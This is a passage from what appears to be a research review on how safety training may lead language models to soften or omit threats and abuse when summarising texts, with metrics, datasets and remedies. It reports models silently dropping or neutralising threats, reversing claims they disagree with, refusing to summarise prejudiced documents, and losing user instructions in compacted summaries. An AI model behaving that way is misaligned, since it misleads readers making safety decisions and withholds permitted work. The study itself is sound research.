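A researcher might instead give a language model the source and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, found that this hardly works. They took medical notes based on recorded consultations and made flawed copies, removing a fact from some and adding or altering a fact in others. Language-model judges of eight designs then scored the flawed and clean notes. Depending on the design, a judge scored the flawed note lower 79% to 94% of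 the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when a fact had been removed, compared with 50% for guessing.

*AbsenceBench* (2025) documents the same weakness outside medicine, using a test in which models had to identify what had been deleted from a text. The task was harder when there were fewer deletions, which suggests that one missing threat in a page of routine facts would be hard to detect. Models did much better when a placeholder marked each gap, but real summaries don't mark what they leave out.

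Fox and colleagues found that rewording the question did not solve the problem, but listing the facts in the consultation and checking the note for each one helped. One system that did this flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the complete ones. A single long prompt with the same procedure flagged 36.9% and 6.2%. Both still missed most of the notes with omissions, but they had to compile the list themselves. In the proposed test, annotators would already have written the list, so the judge would only need to answer questions such as "Does the summary report a threat to kill her?"

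*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) describes two similar approaches. One breaks reference texts into single facts and uses entailment to check whether a model's answer contains each fact. The other uses question-and-answer pairs instead. Both reverse the usual direction of an entailment check, so a summary that leaves out a threat scores lower.

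A different approach avoids asking a judge anything. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, change one fact in the source, keep the summary as it is, and see how much less likely a language model finds that summary:

$$\Delta=\ell(S\mid X)-\ell(S\mid X')$$

$X$ is the source, $X'$ is the source with the changed fact, and $\ell$ is the average log-probability of the words in the summary $S$. Suppose $X'$ replaces "I'll kill you" with "I'll come with you". This change should make a summary that reports a death threat much less likely, but barely affect the likelihood of one that leaves it out.

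Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this method on 80 pairs of meeting summaries, in which one summary included a particular fact and the other omitted it. Given one summary of each kind, the method rated the incomplete one as more likely to have an omission 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the scoring model. The best alternative did so 64% of the time. But the scores also changed when the researchers reworded the fact without changing its meaning, and correcting for this lowered the figure to between 59% and 62%. This is a serious weakness for measuring softening, which requires distinguishing changes of meaning from changes of wording. The scoring model's own safety training might also affect how it scores a threat, but nobody has tested this.

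People should therefore make the final decisions, at least on a large sample. Fox and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, so the difficulty in detecting omissions may be specific to models. If researchers use a model as a judge, they should measure its errors on toxic and neutral units separately. A judge that failed to recognise politely worded reports of abuse would count them as missing and wrongly penalise the model version that produced them.

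### Deciding which facts are important

The test can identify selective omission only if the importance scores are reliable, and without clear instructions they can be close to arbitrary. When Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of missing medical facts, their agreement was only 0.18, barely better than chance. With a written guide, agreement rose to 0.66, though part of the rise may be due to the different pair of models and the larger number of facts in the second comparison.

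For complaints, a guide could base each score on what a personnel officer has to do. A fact would score 3 if leaving it out could change whether she opens an investigation, 2 if she would need it during one, and 1 if it is background. The death threat and the slur would clearly score 3.

Researchers could also use human-written summaries to learn which facts are important. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) did this with 5,000 hospital admissions. A model labelled each of 2.9 million sentences from the patients' notes as absent from the doctor's summary, indirectly reflected in it or directly stated. Lin and colleagues then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a doctor would include, and used it to find important facts missing from AI-written summaries. Across 25 test summaries, it found an average of 5.6 omissions per summary that at least one of two doctors considered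 meaningful, compared with 3.3 for a method that asked a language model to judge importance.

This approach has two drawbacks for toxic text. Old complaint summaries may be softened, if the officers who wrote them were embarrassed by the language or wanted to protect a colleague. A model trained on those summaries would learn that slurs are unimportant. Lin and colleagues also treat an indirect mention as enough to cover a fact, so "there was an incident with her supervisor" might count as covering the death threat. The proposed test should count vague mentions separately.

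Human summaries also make poor lists of facts. Fox and colleagues checked 98 notes by clinicians against the consultations they described, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. The most common problem was missing facts. Annotators should therefore take the facts from the source text.

Annotators also need to link repeated statements of the same fact. In the medical notes, 32% of facts appeared in more than one place. If a complaint describes a threat twice, the threat should count as one unit, and a summary that reports it once has kept it.

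### Lessons from other kinds of omission

Political censorship poses a similar measurement problem, because a model can refuse to discuss a subject or leave something out without saying so. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025) analysed 156,486 descriptions of political figures written by 14 models. They called refusals hard censorship and selective omissions soft censorship, and measured soft censorship only in descriptions that weren't refusals.

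There was no agreed list of what each description should contain, so the study used the models' consensus. If at least 80% of the models accused someone of a particular crime, the study counted leaving that accusation out as soft censorship. For example, 310 people from one group of developed countries had at least one such accusation, and GPT-4o left one out for 9% of them.

A consensus rule would fail if safety training made every model avoid the same thing. If none of the 14 models mentioned a death threat, the rule wouldn't count it as an omission. Lists written by people don't have this weakness. Noels and colleagues also didn't control for length, and some of the models that omitted the most gave shorter answers on average, which is a good reason to fix summary length.

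Refusals need separate treatment in the proposed test too. Suppose the safety-tuned version refuses 20 of 100 sources and, on the rest, matches the other version's toxic recall of 0.75 and neutral recall of 0.67. If a refusal counts as an empty summary, its recalls fall to 0.60 and 0.53, and $D$ is only −0.02. That is correct as a measure of selective omission, since a refusal omits everything, but it does not show that readers got no summary for a fifth of the sources. Dropping the refused sources would be worse if they were the most abusive ones. Researchers should report the refusal rate, the recall with refusals counted as empty, and the recall on sources that both versions summarised.

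A model's written reasoning can also help show whether it detected the content its summary omits. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers to find what the answers leave out. If the reasoning mentions a death threat and the summary doesn't, the model must have detected the threat before dropping it. Reasoning that omits the threat is weak evidence that the model missed it, because GPT-4o often altered claims without any sign of this in its reasoning.

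Researchers can control what goes into the source by planting text in it, as one study of AI agents did. An agent uses a language model to work through a long task, and when its record of the work gets too long, the software replaces the record with a summary. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, planted instructions such as "do not delete any emails until I confirm" in long records and checked whether the summaries kept them. On average, the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions.

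Researchers could plant toxic sentences in the same way. They would insert either a threat or an equally important neutral fact at the same place in a long neutral document, then compare how often each appears in the summary. This removes differences in position and length, which affected Wang and colleagues' results. However, a threat looks odd in the middle of an unrelated document, and a model might drop it for that reason.

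Wang and colleagues also measured whether the agent still followed the instruction afterwards. Their formula compares its behaviour with what it would have done without the instruction and with what it did when they repeated the instruction after the summary. Applied to human readers, it would be

$$\text{Effective retention}=\frac{c_{\text{summary}}-c_{\text{nothing}}}{c_{\text{source}}-c_{\text{nothing}}}$$

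where each $c$ is the share of readers who correctly answer a question such as "Did the supervisor threaten her?" If 50% guess correctly with no text, 95% are right after reading the complaint and 65% after reading the summary, the summary conveys a third of what it could (15 points out of 45). This would catch a summary that technically mentions the threat but so vaguely that readers miss it.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) extracted 269 user instructions from 44 real coding sessions and checked which ones survived the next summary. The omissions were clearly selective. Summaries lost 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model keeps what is needed to continue the task, and that instructions about what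 not to do aren't needed for that.

Safety training probably doesn't explain that pattern, since the instructions were about programming. A model could likewise drop threats more often than neutral facts for reasons unrelated to safety, such as ranking a quarrel as less relevant than a stock problem. Low toxic recall in one model is therefore weak evidence of an effect of safety training, so the test also needs a version of the model trained without safety data.

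The overall loss also depended on the judge. The measured share of instructions dropped from the summaries was 19% with one model as judge and 24.5% with a judge from another model family. A difference of that size could hide a small effect of safety data, or produce a false one if the judge treated the two versions' writing styles differently.

### Where the sources could come from

Real harassment complaints would be the most useful sources, but they are confidential. For a similar reason, Lin and colleagues couldn't publish their hospital notes, so their results are harder to check. Researchers could write realistic complaints themselves, as Fox and colleagues did with some of their consultations, or use public collections of toxic text.

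The table compares six of these collections. The agreement scores all run from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), but they are calculated with different statistics, so small differences mean little.

| Collection | Texts | Agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Social Bias Frames (2020) | Social media posts with the stereotypes they imply | 0.51 on toxicity |
| HateXplain (2021) | Social media posts with the words behind each label | 0.46 on toxicity |
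| ToxicSpans (2022) | Online comments with marked passages | 0.55 on passages |
| ToxiGen (2022) | Machine-written statements about 13 minority groups | 0.64 on toxicity |
| TRuST (2025) | Posts and machine-written texts, mostly from older sets | 0.56 on toxicity, 0.55 on passages |
| ToxiREX (2026) | Reddit threads in six languages | 0.42 on toxicity |

The first four datasets are now mainly of historical interest. Atil and colleagues drew on three of them for TRuST, which has roughly 300,000 examples. They had people relabel 11,498 of these and used models to label the rest. They found ToxiGen's original labels particularly unreliable, because its creators had assumed that a toxic prompt always produces a toxic text.

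TRuST's texts are too short to summarise, and its marked passages average only 1.91 words. The annotators usually marked just a slur or a swear word, which isn't a unit of content, so someone would still have to turn it into a statement such as "he called her an ethnic slur". TRuST would be more useful as a source of toxic sentences to insert into longer documents.

*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) is a better source of whole texts. Three people annotated each of just under 3,000 comments, reading them in their original threads. The annotators recorded what a toxic comment implies and marked the words that identify its target. They also marked counterspeech, which would help separate abuse from replies to it.

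In one thread, users argue about whether Ukrainian refugees should have joined a Pride parade in Poland. The annotators found toxic implications in five of its ten comments. The summary "Two users disagree about whether refugees should protest in their host country" would be accurate, but it would omit that one user accused the other of justifying rape and of being homophobic.

GPT-4o chose which threads the annotators saw, so the collection may be missing abuse that GPT-4o overlooks. The annotators also counted any comment that *might* come across as toxic or polarising, which covers much more than abuse. Nobody has split the threads into units or scored their importance, so researchers would have to do both.

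### When annotators disagree

The agreement scores show that trained annotators often disagree about what is toxic. More training would resolve some of this disagreement, but not all. Schouten and colleagues re-examined 47 English comments to find out why annotators had described them differently. The annotators had given identical answers for 34% to 82% of the comments, depending on the question. After the researchers corrected mistakes and counted answers that could both be true as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. For one comment about Islam and an earthquake in Turkey, one annotator named Muslim Turks as the target, another named President Erdoğan and a third named his government, and all three readings were reasonable.

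A majority vote would throw this information away. Researchers could instead let each unit count as toxic in proportion to the annotators who marked it. If $t_i$ is that share for unit $i$, and $k_i$ is 1 when the summary keeps the unit and 0 when it doesn't, then

$$T=\frac{\sum t_i k_i}{\sum t_i}\qquad N=\frac{\sum (1-t_i)\,k_i}{\sum (1-t_i)}$$

Suppose all annotators call a threat toxic, 60% call a sarcastic remark toxic, and none call a date toxic. A summary that keeps the remark and the date but drops the threat has a toxic recall of 0.6/1.6, or 0.38. With a majority vote, it would be 0.50, because the remark would count as much as the threat.

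It would also help to report the results separately for clear and disputed units. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, measure disagreement with normalised entropy:

$$H=\frac{-\sum p(x)\log p(x)}{\log n}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the share of annotators who chose label $x$, and $n$ is the number of possible labels. With five annotators and two labels, a unanimous vote gives 0, a four-to-one vote gives 0.72, and a three-to-two vote gives 0.97.

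Brown and colleagues compared labels from three models with those of human annotators on toxicity, offensiveness and politeness. How much the annotators disagreed with each other was by far the strongest predictor of whether a model would agree with any one of them, while their gender, race and education made little difference. A model that marks toxic passages is therefore least reliable on passages that people disagree about, where a milder description might also be a fair reading of the source. If safety data lowered toxic recall only on disputed units, one could question whether the model was leaving out abuse. A drop on units that every annotator had marked as toxic, such as the death threat, would be much stronger evidence that it was.

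## How softened summaries could mislead decisions

Leaving a fact out of a summary affects a decision only if the reader would have acted on that fact. A personnel officer who knows about the death threat in the warehouse complaint might separate the two employees the same day, but would do nothing differently after learning that the shift ended at ten.

### What three readers need to know

Decisions based on toxic text often depend on who the target is, what the speaker intends, how serious the act is and how often it has happened. The table gives invented examples for three readers.

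| Reader and decision | Source | Summary | What the reader misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A moderator decides whether to delete a post or call the police | "Someone should set fire to the Elm Street mosque on Friday, when it's full." | "The user criticises a local mosque." | Severity. Softening turns a call for arson into criticism. |
| An investigator decides whether messages amount to harassment | Fourteen messages in three weeks, the last of which includes the recipient's home address | "A former colleague sent her some unwelcome messages." | Repetition and possible intent. Softening hides the number of messages, and omission removes the address. |
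| A social worker decides how soon to visit | "He choked her on Sunday and said next time he'd finish it." | "She reports tension with her partner." | Severity and target. Softening hides both the violence and who is in danger. |

A summary can also mislead a moderator by including the abuse without its context. Suppose a woman posts a message full of sexual insults that a stranger sent her and asks how to report him. If the summary describes the post only as containing sexual insults about a woman, the moderator may delete the victim's post and leave the stranger's account alone.

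Summarising usually merges similar events, so threats made on three different days may become a single threat. An investigator also needs to know the terms of a threat. "Go to HR and I'll kill you" suggests that the supervisor wanted to stop the employee from reporting him, which "he threatened her" leaves out.

For the social worker, "there was violence in the home" would be accurate but wouldn't identify the attacker. If the client was the attacker, a colleague might visit alone without knowing the risk.

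A summary that reversed its source's meaning without any sign of the change would mislead all three readers. But Zahraei and colleagues found almost no such reversals in summaries of informal posts, so vague and incomplete summaries are probably the greater danger.

### How many threats a reviewer could miss

Take an invented organisation with 1,000 files, of which 50 contain a credible threat. A reviewer who reads every file in full catches 90% of the threats, or 45. She then switches to summaries, which leave out the threat in 20% of the 50 files. She can't catch those ten, but she still catches 90% of the other 40:

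$$50\times 0.8\times 0.9=36$$

The number of missed threats rises from 5 to 14. Quality checks could overlook the problem, because the ten bad summaries make up only 1% of the total. A manager who compared 50 random summaries with their sources would have about a 60% chance of missing all ten.

The reviewer could recover some of these threats by opening the source whenever a checking program flags a summary as possibly incomplete. If the program flags a share $f$ of the ten bad summaries, she catches

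$$36+10\times f\times 0.9=36+9f$$

The previous section described a checking prompt that flagged 36.9% of medical notes with omissions and 6.2% of complete ones. The table applies those rates to the 1,000 files, assuming the other 990 summaries are complete.

| When the reviewer opens the source | Files opened | Threats caught, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 36.0 |
| For 65 files chosen at random | 65 | 36.6 |
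| When a checker with those rates flags the summary | 65 | 39.3 |
| When a perfect checker flags the summary | 10 | 45.0 |

So even a mediocre checker is much better than random checks that take the same effort, though the reviewer still misses nearly six threats she would have caught from the full text. The checker might also do worse on threats than on medical facts.

The outcome also depends on how the summaries fail. If the model refused to summarise the ten files, she would open them all and catch 45 threats, as before. If it softened the threats to "a heated exchange" and she grew suspicious enough to open half the files, she would catch 40.5. But opening the source whenever a summary mentions hostility would not help when the summary mentions only a stock count.

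The comparison assumes that she has time to read everything. If she could read only 600 files in full, chosen at random, she would catch 27 threats on average, nine fewer than with the faulty summaries. She would have to read more than 800 to catch more threats than she would with the summaries. An organisation with a large backlog could reasonably prefer the summaries, provided it knows roughly how often they fail.

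Safety training might explain only some of the omissions. If the same model trained without safety data left out the threat in six of the 50 files, safety training would account for four of the ten omissions, and therefore 3.6 of the nine extra missed threats. The 20% omission rate is also invented, since nobody has measured how often summaries drop credible threats.

### Omissions in medical and care records

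The best measurements of lost information come from medicine. For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) recruited 50 doctors to check 450 notes that a model had written from transcripts of mock consultations. The notes covered 25 consultations, each written up under 18 set-ups. Two doctors compared each note with its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements.

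The doctors found that 1,712 of the 49,590 transcript sentences contained relevant information that the notes left out. They classed 286 of these omissions as major, meaning the missing information could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. Just over half of the major omissions concerned the patient's current problem. By comparison, there were 84 major hallucinations.

The omission rate of 3.45% understates the losses, because a transcript also contains greetings and small talk that no note should include. The average of about 3.8 omissions per note, 0.6 of them major, is more informative. Asgari and colleagues cite an estimate that doctors' own notes have at least four omissions each. The two counts may define omissions differently, but they suggest that replacing a model with a person would not remove the problem.

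Major omissions across 25 notes varied with the set-up, from 10 with one prompt to 47 when the model first had to list the facts in the transcript. An omission rate measured in one tool is therefore a poor guide to the rate in another, even if both use the same model.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 sometimes left out relevant information when summarizing 100 emergency visits, but that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average. A low average can still include a few dangerous errors, and researchers have rarely looked for them. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for studies of medical summaries, cites a review in which only one of 30 such studies analysed the risk to patients.

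These experiments show that models leave out facts that matter to a decision even when there may be nothing offensive to avoid. The experiments did not test toxic content.

### When the wording depends on the person

Social care records provide evidence closer to softening. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 descriptions of older people's needs, written by social workers in London, and made a second version of each with the person's gender swapped. Four models summarised both versions at six length settings. The two versions differed only in gender, so consistent differences between the summaries must have come from the models.

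Google's Gemma was often vaguer about women than about men. In one pair of summaries, it wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary described a serious fall and a fractured bone in his neck, while the woman's described "her healthcare needs". Both women's summaries are accurate, but they omit the details that would help a care manager judge how urgent the case is.

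Across all the summaries, the difference was modest. Gemma used about 5% more words related to physical health for men than for women, and about 8% more related to mental health. Rickman also checked for invented diagnoses and found only 18 invented medical terms across all four models, so the differences came mainly from omissions in the women's summaries.

Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences on any measure. This suggests that language models don't inevitably introduce the vagueness when summarising, although the experiment doesn't show which part of Gemma's training caused it. Rickman argues that vaguer summaries could lead to women getting less care or getting it later, but did not test whether care managers would decide differently. An in-person assessment might correct some of the errors.

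The experiment provides little evidence about toxic text, partly because Rickman excluded records that mentioned domestic violence, which might not describe a comparable situation after the swap. But one pair of summaries does involve abuse. In the summaries by T5, a Google model from 2019, the woman was "verbally and physically abusive", whereas the man was reluctant to accept a skin cream. A carer who read only the man's summary would have had no warning of abuse. T5 predates the safety training of modern chatbots, so a model can omit a report of abuse without such training, though one pair can't show how often this happens.

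### Summaries of human-rights material

The organisation that runs a summarising tool can also change what readers find out by changing the model's hidden instructions. Roya Pakzad examined this in *Don't Trust the Salt* (2026), which deals with human-rights material. According to The Automated Daily's podcast notes, *Multilingual prompt steering in summaries & AI safety evaluation to guardrails* (2026), Pakzad found that small changes to these instructions can alter what a summary emphasises and leaves out, especially between English and Farsi.

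An asylum officer who reads a softened account of police violence can't tell whether the model's training or the tool's instructions softened it. She would make the same mistake either way, but the fix would differ. An organisation can quickly rewrite its own instructions, but usually only the developer can change the safety training.

Some organisations add a guardrail, a separate program that checks a model's answers against a written policy. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a Mozilla.ai experiment based on work by Pakzad and Daniel Nissani, tested three guardrails on answers to questions about asylum. One, Glider, scored answers from 0 to 4. When the researchers replaced an English policy with the same policy in Farsi, Glider's scores changed by at least two points for 22 to 32 of the 60 answers from each of three models. Scores from another guardrail, FlowJudge, changed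 by that much for at most two answers.

These were answers to questions, not summaries, but if an agency used a guardrail like Glider to decide which summaries were safe to show, whether an officer saw an account of torture might depend on the language of the policy.

### Do altered summaries change what readers do?

There is some evidence that softened summaries can mislead people's decisions, though it concerns shopping. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* found that people were 32% more likely to buy a product after reading a chatbot's summary of a review than after reading the review itself. The summaries changed the sentiment of the reviews in 26.5% of cases, and the researchers attribute the effect on buyers to more positive framing.

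Applying that figure to an investigator would be a mistake, because buying headphones is a low-stakes choice and someone who has to justify a decision in writing will probably read more carefully. But an investigator who never sees the source can't correct for a threat missing from the summary, however carefully they read.

Summaries don't always make text more positive. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. GPT-4o-mini then labelled each source and summary positive, neutral or negative. Adding up the shifts in each direction gives these ranges across the four models:

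| Source | Summary more positive than the source | Summary more negative than the source |
|---|---|---|
| News interviews | 11.6% to 16.4% | 9.8% to 10.6% |
| Product reviews | 6.5% to 10.7% | 7.3% to 23.8% |

The most common change was towards neutral, for both negative interviews and positive reviews. Safety training doesn't easily explain why a model would tone down praise for a pair of headphones, so some of the softening may come from a general tendency to write in a flat, balanced style. That tendency would still be harmful for someone reading summaries of abuse complaints, because almost all the complaints are negative and a more neutral summary makes them sound milder.

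Alessa and colleagues also found that 4.0% to 7.6% of the summaries matched the beginning of the source noticeably better than the middle. People often describe the events in a complaint in the order they happened, and the worst incident may come late. In the warehouse complaint, the stock count comes first and the death threat comes near the end, so this bias could leave the threat out of the summary even if the model had no tendency to omit toxic content.

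AI summaries of hotel reviews seem to be more positive than the reviews themselves. Quan and Shen (2026) presented evidence of this from 905 TripAdvisor hotels in their slides, *Soft Deception by Design*. Holtz, who discussed the work, called the result striking but asked whether it would hold under other measures of sentiment. The same question applies to summaries of abuse, because a sentiment measure might count both "he threatened to kill her" and "he was rude to her" simply as negative.

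### The case for milder wording

Softened summaries also have benefits. A moderator may read hundreds of abusive posts in a shift, and a summary can spare her the slurs and graphic details in most of them. It can do the same for a victim checking an account of her own case, or a colleague who only needs to book a meeting room for the hearing. It would be hard to justify always showing them the original words.

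Many readers also need only the gist. For example, a manager counting the complaints each warehouse received this month doesn't need to know what anyone said.

These are good reasons to describe abuse instead of quoting it, but weaker reasons to leave it out. A moderator who reads "the user criticises a local mosque" will either leave up a call for arson or have to open the post and read the abuse anyway. If she reads "the user calls for an arson attack on a named mosque during Friday prayers", she can act at once and needs to read the original only if the wording is in dispute.

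The gist can also be wrong. If the warehouse complaint appears in the monthly count as a stock dispute, the manager will see one too few harassment cases. One such error hardly matters among 300 complaints, but if such errors are common, a warehouse with a serious harassment problem could look like one with poor record-keeping.

Some details may be distressing however plainly a summary reports them, and a reader who has experienced violence might reasonably want a version without them. An organisation can give that reader the shorter version and an investigator a fuller one, as long as neither mistakes the shorter version for the whole account.

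### Hateful claims in respectable wording

Softening can also make contempt look like a reasonable opinion. Suppose a council asks residents about a planned refugee hostel and receives 200 comments. Forty call refugees vermin or rapists, and thirty ask for better street lighting. A summary that reads "many residents raised concerns about safety" would hide the difference between the two groups.

A councillor who reads this summary may conclude that seventy people share a practical worry. She might reject the hostel, or promise more police patrols to people who simply don't want refugees nearby. The summary is also unfair to the thirty residents who asked for lighting, because it combines their request with abuse. A better summary would say that forty comments insult refugees as a group and thirty ask for better lighting.

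A softened summary can keep a post's hateful meaning, as SAFE-TD found for detoxified posts, but it can also leave out whose view it is. "The writer calls refugees criminals" describes one person's prejudice, while "concerns about crime among refugees" could come from a police report.

*Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that news summaries from 27 models often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis and omission, than summaries written by people. The amount of framing varied considerably with the topic and the model's training. The benchmark doesn't measure whether the framing makes hateful claims more acceptable.

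However, an accurate summary of the forty comments would repeat the accusation that refugees are rapists, and the council may not want that in a public document. The summary could instead say only that forty comments were abusive towards refugees. The councillor would then know how many comments to discount, and the document would not spread the accusation further.

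## Ways to keep the information without repeating the abuse

A model can largely follow Braun and colleagues' rule against reproducing hateful or threatening language if it describes the abuse instead of repeating it. Getting models to do this reliably is harder. Researchers have tried changing the prompt, the training and the model's internal activity.

### Describing the abuse

The faithful summary of the warehouse complaint in the first section already describes the slur and the threat. A fuller version could also point to the exact words:

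> An employee reports that on 4 March, after her stock count came out forty boxes short, her supervisor insulted her intelligence in front of two drivers and called her a slur for people of her ethnic background. When she said she would report him, he threatened to kill her if she went to HR. She asks to move to the day team. (For the exact words, see sentences 4 and 6 of the complaint.)

The note at the end lets an investigator find the wording quickly, while everyone else who handles the file can avoid it. The descriptions also have to be specific, because a vague one loses almost as much information as leaving the content out.

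| In the complaint | Specific description | Vague description | What the vague one hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a useless idiot" | He insulted her intelligence in front of two drivers | He was unprofessional | The insult and the witnesses |
| The slur | He called her a slur for people of her ethnic background | He used inappropriate language | The attack on her ethnicity |
| "Go to HR and I'll kill you" | He threatened to kill her if she went to HR | She felt unsafe | The threat and the reason for it |

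The rule Braun and colleagues propose is easier to defend for slurs than for threats. Most readers lose little when a summary describes a slur instead of quoting it. The wording of a threat is often evidence, and quoting this threat would demean no group. An organisation could reasonably have its summaries describe slurs but quote threats, at least in the version for investigators.

Describing abuse, unlike quoting it, also requires the model to interpret it. "You'll be sorry" could be a threat of violence or of a bad job reference, and a summary that called it a death threat would be unfair to the supervisor. This is another reason to point readers to the original sentence.

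### Summaries of how a conversation turned hostile

Sometimes hostility builds up over a long exchange in which no single message is very serious. *How did we get here?* (Hua, Chernogor and colleagues, 2024) develops summaries for such exchanges that cover people's tone and tactics more than their opinions. It uses conversations from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to challenge their opinions. Half ended in a toxic comment that moderators removed, and the other half, on matching topics, did not.

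The researchers removed the toxic comment and the three comments before it from each conversation that turned toxic, and the last three comments from each civil conversation. They then tested whether a summary of the remaining comments helped people or programs guess which conversations had turned toxic.

At first, annotators who wrote these summaries alone kept leaving out things they took for granted. The researchers therefore added a second annotator, who couldn't see the conversation and asked the first one questions, such as whether a comment was openly rude or just blunt. The pairs wrote 50 summaries, averaging 71 words, in about 140 hours of work. The researchers also gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a prompt based on the same procedure.

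The table shows how often 20 students and a GPT-3.5 classifier guessed correctly. Chance would give 50%.

| What they read | Students' accuracy | Students' average time | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The conversation itself | 60% | 132 seconds | 60.0% |
| An ordinary machine summary | Not tested | Not tested | 58.3% |
| A machine summary of tone and tactics | 59% | 45 seconds | 67.3% |
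| A human summary of tone and tactics | 62% | 31 seconds | Not tested |

Both kinds of machine summary had an 80-word limit, so the ordinary ones left out signs of hostility that they had room for. The students benefited mainly in speed. Their accuracy was barely better than chance even with the full conversation, so matching it is a low bar. The test also measures prediction, and because the researchers had removed the worst comment, a summary could do well without reporting any abuse.

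A machine summary can soften hostility even when the model is prompted about tone. In the human summary of an argument about capitalism, one speaker "rudely" dismisses another's answer. In the machine summary, the second speaker is "perceiving" the first one's questions as confrontational, which presents the first speaker's behavior as the second speaker's impression. The same change in the warehouse complaint would turn "he threatened to kill her" into "she felt threatened".

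All 20 human summaries that Hua and colleagues examined mentioned tone, compared with 75% of the machine summaries of the same conversations. A larger share of the words in the machine summaries was about the topic, although the prompt discouraged this. Hua and colleagues suspect that models learned to focus on topic from ordinary summaries in their pretraining data. If so, models would leave some hostility out of summaries even without safety training.

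Later researchers have mostly pursued the prediction task. *Toxicity Ahead* (2025) adapts the method to discussions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, by adding patterns seen in arguments there. In *Forecasting Communication Derailments Through Conversation Generation* (2025), Zhang, McKeown and Muresan had a model write several possible continuations of a conversation and based the forecast on the majority prediction. This improved on earlier results, but a moderator can't learn from possible continuations what people have already said.

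*Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) describes the use of such forecasting methods in new settings as heavily underexplored. Personnel complaints would be one such setting. Hua and colleagues warn against using the summaries, or forecasts based on them, to automate moderation decisions.

### Marking the abuse before summarising

A program can also find the abusive messages first and pass that information to the summarising model. Tan, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSpeech*, built a tool for analysing abusive conversations that works in three steps:

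1. A classifier labels each message as toxic or not.
2. The software groups messages about the same topic, even if small talk interrupts them.
3. A language model summarises each group, with an instruction to take the toxic labels into account.

The aim is to keep the abuse identifiable in the summary, including patterns such as coercive control, in which one person gradually takes over another's life. Using a classifier to judge each message should help with obvious abuse, because the model no longer has to decide whether a threat is worth mentioning. It may help less with coercive control, because a message such as "I see you've changed your locks" looks harmless when it is judged separately from the earlier ones.

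Tan and colleagues emphasise their results on classifying messages, which don't show whether the summaries report more of the abuse. A fair test would have the same model summarise the same conversations with and without the labels.

SafeSpeech can also show which sentences led a model to call a conversation abusive. It removes each sentence $s_i$ from the source $X$ in turn and measures how much harder the model's output $Y$ becomes to predict:

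$$R(s_i)=\text{PPL}(Y\mid X\text{ without }s_i)-\text{PPL}(Y\mid X)$$

PPL is perplexity, which is higher when a model gives a text a lower probability. The method was originally meant to trace summaries back to their sources, so it could also help a personnel officer. Suppose a summary of the complaint has a perplexity of 6. If removing the sentence with the death threat from the complaint raises this to 15, the summary probably reports the threat, and the tool could link the two. If the perplexity rises only to 6.1, the summary probably omits the threat. Like the similar method in the section on measurement, this one might register a change of wording as a change of meaning.

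### Asking for a faithful summary

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. Zahraei and colleagues added an instruction telling the model to report only what the document states, to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment" about whether the claim is true, and to be strictly faithful to the source. They tested it on 15 models. The table shows the share of faithful summaries for eight of them when the documents contained claims that models reject.

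| Model | Prejudiced claims, before → after | All rejected claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.9% → 96.8% | 78.6% → 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 68.1% → 98.6% | 83.2% → 97.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53.9% → 88.3% | 69.6% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 82.6% → 93.6% | 85.0% → 93.5% |
| Tulu-3 70B after DPO | 32.6% → 56.7% | 65.5% → 77.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.2% → 39.7% | 66.7% → 75.5% |
| Tulu-3 8B | 50.0% → 38.3% | 73.2% → 68.0% |
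| Gemma-3 12B | 86.9% → 60.6% | 86.7% → 80.1% |

The median improvement across the 15 models was 8.8 points. The instruction made four models worse, one by only 0.3 points and the other three by 2.1 to 6.6. Zahraei and colleagues report that it made five worse, but the fifth didn't change.

The researchers conclude that prompting can't be considered a solution, partly because GPT-4o still reversed some claims. In one case, the document presented people with mental illness as inherently dangerous, and GPT-4o wrote in its summary that research had found no evidence for this. For GPT-4o, though, the faithfulness instruction looks like a good but imperfect remedy. When the researchers left out the line "You are a helpful assistant", GPT-4o silently reversed 14.8% of safety-related claims without the instruction and 0.3% with it, a fall from about 57 documents to one.

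The instruction against adding comments helped much less with Claude's summaries of prejudiced claims, because Claude had mostly refused to summarise those documents and the instruction doesn't address refusal. On mathematics, where Claude had often added corrections, the share of its summaries that were faithful rose from 64.3% to 91.3%.

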